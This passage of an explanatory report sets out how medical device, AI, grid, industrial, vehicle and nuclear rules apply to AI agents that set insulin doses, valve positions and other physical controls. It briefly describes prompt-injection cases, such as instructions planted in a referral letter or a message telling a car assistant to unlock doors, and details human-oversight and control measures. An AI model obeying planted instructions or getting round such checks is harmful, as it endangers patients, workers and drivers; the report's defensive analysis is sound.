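The AI Act is also binding and adds duties that depend on how AI is used. An AI system is "high-risk" if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and needs assessment by a notified body. That would include most AI systems that adjust treatment.

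Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and monitor the system in use. Suppliers and hospitals must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period. The article doesn't require tamper-evident logs or an entry for every tool call.

Article 14, on human oversight, requires suppliers to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or override its output, and stop it in a safe state. The hospital must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The article doesn't require approval of each action, so a nurse who watches the infusion and can take over might be enough. "Safe state" needs careful interpretation for the insulin agent, because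 it is usually safe to stop the agent, but the patient may be harmed if the insulin stops too.

Article 15 requires systems to be accurate, robust and secure, and to resist attempts by outsiders to change their behaviour, including through inputs designed to make the model err. Instructions planted in a referral letter seem to count as such inputs, although the article doesn't mention prompt injection. Suppliers can choose which defences to use.

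These duties don't apply to medical devices yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2027, but amendments in 2026 delayed them to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. For high-risk systems the Act lists by use, such as those for recruitment, the date is now 2 December 2027. In December 2025, as part of a revision of the device rules, the European Commission also proposed that most high-risk articles no longer apply directly to medical devices. If legislators accept this, similar duties could come through device law instead. For now, the Medical Device Regulation is the main law covering an insulin agent on sale in the EU.

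### The UK and IEC 81001-5-1

Great Britain still uses the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which follow older EU directives. They require manufacturers to validate software and to prevent or indicate dangerous flow rates, but they don't expressly mention unauthorised access. Northern Ireland follows the EU's current device regulation. Many pumps in British hospitals meet the newer EU requirements because Great Britain accepts devices with the EU's CE mark for a transitional period. Since June 2025, manufacturers selling in Great Britain have had stricter duties to monitor devices after sale and report serious incidents. The EU AI Act doesn't apply to devices sold only in Great Britain.

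England also places a duty on the hospital. Two NHS standards, DCB0129 for makers of health software and DCB0160 for organisations that deploy it, require a clinical safety officer and a written record of hazards. A hospital that connected an insulin agent to its pumps would have to consider how that combination could harm patients.

IEC 81001-5-1, an international standard from 2021, covers how makers develop and maintain secure health software. It requires makers to model threats, design and test against those threats, and handle vulnerabilities after release. It doesn't specify an encryption method or a token's lifetime, so two makers could both comply and protect their devices differently. Neither FDA nor the EU makes the standard compulsory. FDA lists it as one framework for secure design and says that following it may partly meet the agency's recommendations on testing. In the EU, makers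 can use it to show that their methods are state of the art.

### Which controls the rules cover

In the table, "required" means binding law mandates the control, at least in general terms, and "recommended" means the control appears only in guidance. The EU device column combines the regulation with its guidance, and the AI Act column shows the duties that take effect in August 2028.

| Control | Section 524B | FDA guidance, February 2026 | HIPAA Security Rule | EU device rules | EU AI Act |
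|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on who or what has access | silent | recommended | required | required | silent |
| Authentication of each command to a device | silent | recommended | silent | recommended | silent |
| Protection against replay | silent | recommended | silent | silent | silent |
| Encryption | silent | recommended | addressable | recommended | silent |
| Safe range for dose or setting | silent | recommended | silent | required | silent |
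| Logs | silent | recommended | required | recommended | required |
| Human oversight | silent | recommended for some harmful commands | silent | silent | required |
| Emergency access to records | silent | silent | required | recommended | silent |
| Patches for known vulnerabilities | required | recommended | silent | recommended | silent |
| Separate authorisation of each tool call | silent | silent | silent | silent | silent |

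A maker may still need a control on which the rules are "silent". Section 524B requires reasonable assurance of security, HIPAA requires a risk analysis, and the AI Act requires risk management. Any of these could lead to a control that the text doesn't name, but a regulator would have to argue that the particular risk made it necessary.

### Who is responsible for the insulin agent

Suppose one company makes the pump, a second supplies the agent and a hospital in the United States runs both. The pump's maker is responsible for the pump's security. Under section 524B it must have a plan for handling vulnerabilities and provide patches, and FDA will probably expect the pump to authenticate commands and check dose ranges. These duties don't make the maker responsible for the agent's medical judgement, unless it sells or promotes the pump for use with that agent.

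The agent's supplier may also be a device maker. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) notes that FDA regulates only some of the AI software used in healthcare as medical devices. Software can fall outside device regulation if it only supports a clinician who can independently review the basis for its recommendation. An agent that sets the pump itself doesn't fit that exception. Its supplier would normally need FDA's permission to sell it for this purpose, and section 524B would then apply to the agent as well as the pump. Even if the agent runs on another company's language model, the supplier has to show that the finished product is safe.

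HIPAA requires the hospital to give the agent its own identity, limit its access, keep audit records and have an emergency procedure. The hospital would also decide who may authorise a 12-hour permission and which nurse takes over when the agent fails, and HIPAA barely covers either decision. In the EU, the AI Act will add duties to train the people who oversee the system, keep logs and stop using the system if it appears dangerous.

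These roles become less clear when a hospital builds the agent itself, as Epic's new platform will allow. A general-purpose platform may not be a medical device, and FDA's rules deal mainly with companies that market devices. It isn't clear when a hospital that connects such a platform to its own pumps becomes a manufacturer. The EU regulation addresses this more directly by letting a hospital make a device for its own use if the device meets the safety requirements and the hospital follows a quality system and can justify why no equivalent product on the market would do. Such a device doesn't need assessment by a notified body, so it may not count as high-risk under the AI Act, even if a commercial version of the same agent would.

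### Where the rules leave the agent out

No rule described here clearly requires a hospital to link each of an agent's actions to the person whose authority it used. HIPAA's audit records might show that the insulin agent opened a laboratory result, and the pump's log might show a change to 2.5. Neither record has to show whether the physician's permission covered the change, or whether the agent had passed part of its authority to a second agent.

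Another gap is that the agent might start to choose different rates if the company behind the language model updates it, even if the supplier leaves its own software unchanged. FDA asks in the discussion paper how makers should detect and evaluate such changes but doesn't yet answer. Innolitics advises device makers to negotiate fixed versions and notice of changes with the model's provider. A hospital could ask its supplier for the same terms.

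The rules are also weak on combinations of devices. Suppose one supplier's agent raises a patient's insulin while another's pauses the tube feed. The EU regulation requires a combination to be safe if the maker intends the devices to be used together, but it may be that neither supplier intended that. FDA's guidance covers connected systems, but each supplier would describe only the connections it knows about. In England, the hospital's hazard record would be a natural place to catch the problem. Elsewhere, it is hard to identify anyone with a specific duty to check the combined effect of the two agents on a patient.

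## What regulators of industry, energy and transport require

Rules for plants and infrastructure tend to put physical safety and continuous operation ahead of secrecy, because people could die if operators can't close a valve in time. Unlike an infusion pump, which can harm one patient, a chemical reactor or a power grid can endanger a whole town.

Medical device law applies mainly to the manufacturer, while many infrastructure rules bind the company that runs a plant for as long as the plant operates. A regulator could therefore penalise an electricity company for connecting an AI agent carelessly, even if every product involved was sound.

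The example here is the reactor described earlier, which runs at 150°C and has a separate system that shuts it down at 180°C. Its fuel valve is 40% open, and an AI agent proposes opening it to 45% to increase production.

### IEC 62443: zones, levels and essential functions

IEC 62443 is a series of international standards for securing industrial control systems. Its parts cover plant owners, system installers and component makers.

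The owner first divides the plant into zones, which are groups of equipment with similar security needs, and defines the permitted connections between them. The agent could have its own zone with a single connection to the control system. The shutdown system belongs in a separate zone.

Each zone then gets a target security level based on the attacker it should withstand. Level 1 covers accidental or casual misuse, and level 2 covers deliberate attacks with simple tools and general skills. Level 3 assumes an attacker with sophisticated tools and knowledge of control systems. Level 4 adds extensive resources and strong motivation.

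Part 3-3 of the series, from 2013, specifies what a control system must be able to do at each level. Some of its requirements matter especially for agents:

| Capability | Required from |
|---|---|
| Identify people and enforce their permissions | Level 1 |
| Check the form and content of values that control the process | Level 1 |
| Identify programs and devices, and enforce their permissions | Level 2 |
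| Refuse traffic between zones unless expressly permitted | Level 2 |
| Give each program a unique identity | Level 3 |
| Detect altered messages by cryptographic means | Level 3 |
| Support approval by two people for actions with serious effects | Level 4 |

A level 1 system only has to identify people, so an agent could connect to it anonymously. An owner who plans to let an agent send commands would need at least level 2, and probably level 3 if the commands cross a network that outsiders might reach. Even level 4 doesn't require the system to compare each command with the agent's current task. The check on values should reject a setting of 450%, but it wouldn't reject 45%.

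The series also limits what security measures may do. Unless a risk assessment supports it, they must not interfere with essential functions, meaning those that protect health, safety and the environment or keep the equipment available. These include the shutdown system and the operator's ability to see and control the process. Part 3-3 gives specific consequences:

- The system must not lock an account that essential functions depend on, even temporarily.
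- Authentication must not prevent a safety shutdown from starting.
- If the server that issues digital certificates fails, essential functions must continue.
- They must also continue if a zone cuts its connections to the others.

A hospital could reasonably lock a records account after five wrong passwords, but locking a control room operator's account during an emergency could cause an explosion. The gateway should therefore be on the agent's route to the valve's control system, not on the operator's. If the gateway fails closed, the agent loses access but the operator can still move the valve.

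### When a voluntary standard becomes binding

IEC 62443 binds a supplier whose contract promises level 2, for example, and a law or licence can extend it to a whole industry.

Sometimes the law refers to good practice without naming a standard. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) requires operators of plants with large amounts of hazardous chemicals to document that their equipment follows "recognized and generally accepted good engineering practices". OSHA has long accepted the US version of IEC 61511, a standard for shutdown systems in process plants, as one such practice. An operator that does not follow it would have to show that its own method is also sound.

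The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), an industry body, drafts reliability standards for electricity. They become mandatory in the United States once the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them, and either body can then enforce them. Penalties can exceed $1 million per violation per day.

### NERC CIP: access to the electricity grid

NERC's Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards sort the grid's computer systems by the harm their misuse could cause. High-impact and medium-impact systems must meet CIP-005, which covers electronic access. Version 7 is in force, and in March 2026 FERC's *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026) approved version 8.

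The start date is slightly unclear. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026) gives 1 April 2028. But under the formula in FERC's order it would be 1 July 2028, the start of the first calendar quarter that begins 24 months after the order took effect on 26 May 2026. Companies can adopt the new version early.

NERC's *CIP-005-8* requires a protected boundary around these systems. The company may permit only the network traffic it needs, must document why it needs it, and must deny all other traffic. Time-sensitive messages between protective relays are exempt because they must arrive within milliseconds.

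Remote sessions have stricter rules:

1. A person who connects from outside must go through an intermediate system, a separate computer that controls access.
2. The company must protect the confidentiality and integrity of the link between the person's computer and the intermediate system. Version 7 specifically requires encryption here.
3. The person must use multi-factor authentication, such as a password and a smart card.
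4. The company must be able to detect active remote sessions by suppliers and cut them off.

It is uncertain whether these rules cover an AI agent. NERC's *CIP Definitions* (2024) limits "interactive remote access" to access that a person initiates, and excludes communication between systems. An agent that connects on its own schedule therefore seems to fall outside the first three rules, though this is less clear if an engineer tells the agent to connect. The fourth rule expressly includes system-to-system connections, so it would cover an agent that a supplier runs remotely. The general rule to deny unneeded traffic applies in every case.

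This gap was probably unintentional. Energy Central points out that nearly all the CIP standards predate generative AI and neither permit nor forbid it. CIP-004 requires training and background checks for people with access, which makes no sense for software. A cautious company could send an agent's sessions through the intermediate system anyway and use a key-bound token in place of the smart card.

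Old equipment may not be able to meet some requirements. Version 8 lets a company depart from the remote-session rules, but not the deny-by-default rule, if it can show that its system can't comply and it finds an equally effective alternative. Companies currently have to apply for such exceptions. FERC worried that letting them decide for themselves would reduce oversight, so it ordered NERC to set criteria and require companies to report each use.

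Most of the grid's systems count as low-impact and are subject to fewer requirements. FERC's *Order No. 918; Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-003-11* (2026) adds requirements to authenticate remote users, protect their credentials in transit and detect malicious traffic. These address the risk that an attacker could misuse many small sites at once. An agent with access to hundreds of sites would create the same risk. Two individual commenters objected that detecting an attack achieves little without a duty to respond. FERC declined to add response duties, noting that companies must already have incident response plans. NERC is separately reviewing whether its standards need to change because of AI.

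### The EU's NIS2 Directive and Cyber Resilience Act

The EU splits these duties between the NIS2 Directive, which covers organisations that run important services, and the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the products they buy.

NIS2 applies mainly to medium-sized and large organisations in listed sectors, including energy, transport, health and chemicals. Member states had to write it into national law by 17 October 2024, though many were late, and a plant has to follow its own country's version. Article 21 requires "appropriate and proportionate" measures against cyber risks. On access and encryption, these must include:

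- policies on access control
- policies and procedures on cryptography and, where appropriate, encryption
- multi-factor or continuous authentication, where appropriate

Senior managers must approve the measures and can be liable for failures. The organisation must warn the authorities of a significant incident within 24 hours, give details within 72 hours, and normally send a final report a month after that. The maximum fine for a chemical producer must be at least €7 million or 1.4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

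NIS2 doesn't mention AI agents or require each command to be authorised. But a plant operator that let an agent use an engineer's login would find it hard to defend its access policy after an accident.

The Cyber Resilience Act is an EU regulation, so it applies directly in every member state. It covers hardware and software products that connect, directly or indirectly, to another device or network, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Cyber Resilience Act*. That includes a valve controller and usually an agent sold as software, but an agent offered purely as an online service may not be covered. Medical devices and most road vehicles are exempt because they have their own rules.

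The Act takes full effect on 11 December 2027. Where the maker's risk assessment shows that they are relevant, it will require:

- protection against unauthorised access, for example through authentication and identity management
- confidentiality of data, for example by encrypting it in storage and in transit
- protection of data, commands, programs and settings against unauthorised changes
- availability of essential functions, even after an attack
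- records of access and changes

The third duty is unusually specific because it mentions commands. A controller that accepts an altered valve setting without detecting the change would probably breach it. US law on medical devices, by contrast, requires only reasonable assurance of security.

Many controllers already in use will not be subject to these duties. Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* explains that products sold before the deadline generally come under the Act only if somebody substantially modifies them. A controller installed in 2026 could run until 2046 without meeting the new requirements. An interface for AI agents added later by its maker might count as a substantial modification.

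The reporting duties are an exception. Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents within 24 hours of becoming aware of them. The duties cover products of any age, including those the maker no longer supports. Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act 24-Hour Reporting Duties Start September 11, 2026* (2026) notes that in July the Commission published more than 80 pages of guidance, which is not binding but will influence regulators.

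Technical standards for the Act are arriving in stages, with more due by 30 October 2027 according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act implementation* timetable. Following an officially recognised standard will be voluntary, but regulators will presume that a product that meets one complies with the duties that standard covers.

### Official advice on AI in control systems

The most direct advice on AI agents in industrial plants, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), is also voluntary. Operational technology means systems that monitor or control physical equipment. Nine agencies from seven countries issued the advice, led by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its Australian counterpart.

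The agencies come closest to prohibiting a use of AI when they advise that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings, because the models may invent facts or be too unreliable. They are more flexible about ordinary control, where they recommend limiting what AI does without a person involved. Problems can escalate before operators notice them, so where AI actively changes the control logic, the plant should require a person to step in at set points. A reading from a second sensor or a crossed safety threshold could trigger this intervention.

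The agencies prefer that AI has no standing connection into the control network. The plant can instead send data out to a separate system, ideally over a one-way link. The agent can then read temperatures and propose 45%, but it can't reach the valve. The agencies also recommend that plants:

- test AI away from live equipment first
- return to conventional automation or manual control if the AI fails or performs badly
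- log the AI under an identity distinct from those of people and other machines
- train operators to check its output against other instruments or their own senses

AI models have become much more capable since the agencies published this advice in December 2025. Better accuracy weakens the objection about invented facts, but the agencies also worried that AI decisions are hard to audit and that AI may not meet the safety standards for certification. The advice's greater weakness is that it recommends "limiting" active control by AI without a person involved, but doesn't specify which commands need approval or how much time the operator should have to decide.

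NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) covers the connection between an agent and its tools, not whether AI should control a plant. It describes what could go wrong if an agent set a valve through MCP. Authorisation is optional in the protocol, and a tool can change what it does after a user has approved it, without new approval. The protocol also doesn't ensure that a repeated request takes effect only once, so a retry could move the valve twice.

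NSA advises treating every action through MCP as potentially high-risk. The tool should check each value against its expected range and the current context, and run with the least access it needs. Messages should have signatures, expiry times and protection against replay. Logs should include the exact values and the identities involved. NSA also recommends scanning the network for unauthorised MCP servers, which would be sensible in a plant where an engineer might have set one up as an experiment.

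The paper cites the November 2025 version of the protocol's specification, so it doesn't cover the July 2026 changes to authorisation. The paper's advice on value ranges and repeated commands would still be needed with a better protocol, because it concerns how organisations build their tools.

### Road vehicles: UN Regulation 155

In 2015 the researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of a moving Jeep Cherokee over the mobile network. They got in through its entertainment system and could interfere with the brakes and engine. The manufacturer recalled 1.4 million vehicles.

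UN Regulation 155 (R155) makes cybersecurity a condition for selling vehicles in countries that apply it. The EU has required it for new models since July 2022 and for all new vehicles since July 2024. Approval has two stages:

1. An authority audits how the manufacturer manages cyber risks during design, production and use. The resulting certificate lasts up to three years.
2. The authority then assesses each vehicle type. The manufacturer must identify the risks, reduce them and test whether its measures work.

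An annex to R155 lists threats and the measures against them. Vehicles must verify the authenticity and integrity of messages they receive, which addresses forged and replayed commands. Manufacturers must use access controls to protect the vehicle's data and code, store cryptographic keys securely, and protect confidential data sent to or from the vehicle. R155 doesn't prescribe an encryption method, but manufacturers must justify any that doesn't follow accepted standards. If a listed measure is irrelevant or insufficient, the manufacturer must use another suitable one.

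After a vehicle is sold, R155 still requires manufacturers to monitor for attacks and report to the authority at least once a year. The authority can withdraw a certificate. Porsche stopped selling the petrol Macan in the EU in 2024 because it judged that redesigning the car's electronics to comply would be too expensive.

Suppose a car has an AI assistant that reads messages aloud and can also unlock the doors. A planted message could tell the assistant to unlock them while the car is parked. Checking the command's authenticity wouldn't help, because the command would come from a genuine part of the car. R155 would require the manufacturer to consider this risk, but wouldn't specify a solution such as asking the driver to confirm. If the manufacturer lets other companies' apps run in the car, it must also secure the environment where they run.

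R155 places no duties on drivers or fleet operators, so it would not cover a delivery company that connected its own agent to its vans, though NIS2 might. The United States doesn't apply R155, and its federal guidance on vehicle cybersecurity is voluntary.

### Nuclear plants: no route in

R155 lets manufacturers decide how to separate the brakes from the entertainment system. Nuclear regulators are stricter. US rules require a reactor's protection system to be separate enough from its control systems that a failure in the controls can't disable it. They also require compliance with parts of IEEE 603, an engineering standard on the independence of safety systems.

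Under a separate cybersecurity rule, 10 CFR 73.54, operators must provide "high assurance" that their safety, security and emergency systems can withstand cyber attacks. Each operator submits a security plan to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and the approved plan becomes a condition of its licence. One-way links appear in NRC guidance, not in the rule, and the guidance becomes binding on an operator that includes it in its plan.

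The NRC's recommended design puts the safety systems in the innermost of several layers of protection. Data may flow outwards from the two innermost layers but not back in. Operators often enforce this with a data diode, a device with a light source on one side and a sensor on the other. The sensor can't send anything back, so a stolen password or software fault can't let data in through the diode.

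An AI agent on the receiving end of a one-way link could read the reactor's temperature but couldn't send a command to the safety systems, even a correct one. In an emergency, it could only advise the operators. A one-way link doesn't stop files that people carry in, so plants also have to control portable drives and laptops. The Stuxnet malware, discovered in 2010, spread partly on USB sticks before it damaged centrifuges at an Iranian enrichment plant.

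These systems are exempt from the NERC standard on electronic access. In May 2025 an executive order required the NRC to revise its regulations and issue final rules by November 2026, so operators should check the current wording.

### Functional safety and unpredictable software

A plant might want to put AI inside the safety system itself. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, makes this very difficult. It defines four safety integrity levels (SILs) by how often a system may fail when needed:

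| Level | Permitted chance of failing in an emergency |
|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |

Engineers can use records of similar valves to estimate how often a valve will stick. Software doesn't wear out, and a design error will cause a failure every time the same conditions arise. IEC 61508 therefore relies on the development process, in which engineers specify what the software must do in each situation, choose suitable design techniques, and verify the result against the specification. Nobody can write such a specification for a large language model's response to every possible input.

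The 2010 edition lists AI for fault correction in a table of software design techniques. It makes no recommendation for or against this use at SIL 1, and recommends against it at SIL 2 and above. Engineers can still justify an exception to the safety assessor, but the justification would be hard to write.

Testing can't easily replace a specification. A system has to handle about 300 realistic emergencies without a failure to show with 95% confidence that it fails in fewer than 1 in 100. Showing that it fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000. If the supplier then updates the model, the earlier results no longer count. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI and functional safety published in 2024, offers guidance rather than requirements.

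The practical solution is to keep AI outside the safety function and assume that it will sometimes fail. IEC 61511 doesn't let engineers assume that an ordinary control system fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. An agent could make dangerous failures more frequent. If its mistakes caused an emergency every year instead of every 10 years, the shutdown system in the earlier example would allow an accident once in 100 years instead of once in 1,000. Restoring the original accident rate would require a shutdown system ten times more reliable, which means moving from SIL 1 to SIL 2.

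### The valve setting

The table shows how these rules would affect the agent at a chemical plant in the EU. Suppose the plant's engineers have set a safe range of 30% to 55% for the fuel valve.

| What the agent tries to do | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read a copy of the reactor's data | Allowed | A one-way copy follows the agencies' advice |
| Suggest 45% to the operator | Operator's judgement | The operator makes the change |
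| Set the valve to 45% itself | Limited | No rule described here forbids it, but NIS2 requires access control and the agencies advise involving a person |
| Set the valve to 70% | Barred by the plant's own limits | The value is outside the safe range |
| Raise the shutdown temperature from 180°C to 190°C | Barred in practice | Functional safety standards require a formal review of such changes |
| Decide when to shut down | Barred in practice | The agent can't meet the requirements for safety software |

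The last two restrictions come from voluntary standards, but a plant operator who ignored them would struggle to satisfy a safety inspector. The EU AI Act adds little here because its list of high-risk uses includes safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, but not in chemical production.

If the plant let the agent set the valve to 45% itself, IEC 62443 at level 3 would require a unique identity for the agent, permissions that the control system enforces, and a cryptographic check on each command. The plant could let the agent move the valve within a narrower range, such as 38% to 46%, and require an operator's approval for anything else. The plant would decide this itself, because none of these rules sets a range.

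In the United States, OSHA's rule on hazardous chemicals would matter more than any cybersecurity law described here. It requires the plant to document safe upper and lower limits for conditions such as temperature and pressure. The plant must also review changes to its technology and procedures before making them, and connecting the agent would almost certainly count as such a change. The review must cover the effect on safety and health, so the engineers would have to work out what happens if the agent sends the wrong setting.

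If the agent only makes suggestions, the operator still has to decide whether 45% is right today. Suppose deposits have built up in the reactor's cooling pipes, so the reactor loses heat more slowly than usual. The agent's calculation may assume clean pipes, while an operator who has read the maintenance log would know about the deposits. At 45%, the temperature might climb past 150°C towards the shutdown limit. The setting is within the safe range and the agent is allowed to suggest it, so only an operator who knows about the deposits would reject it before the shutdown system has to act.
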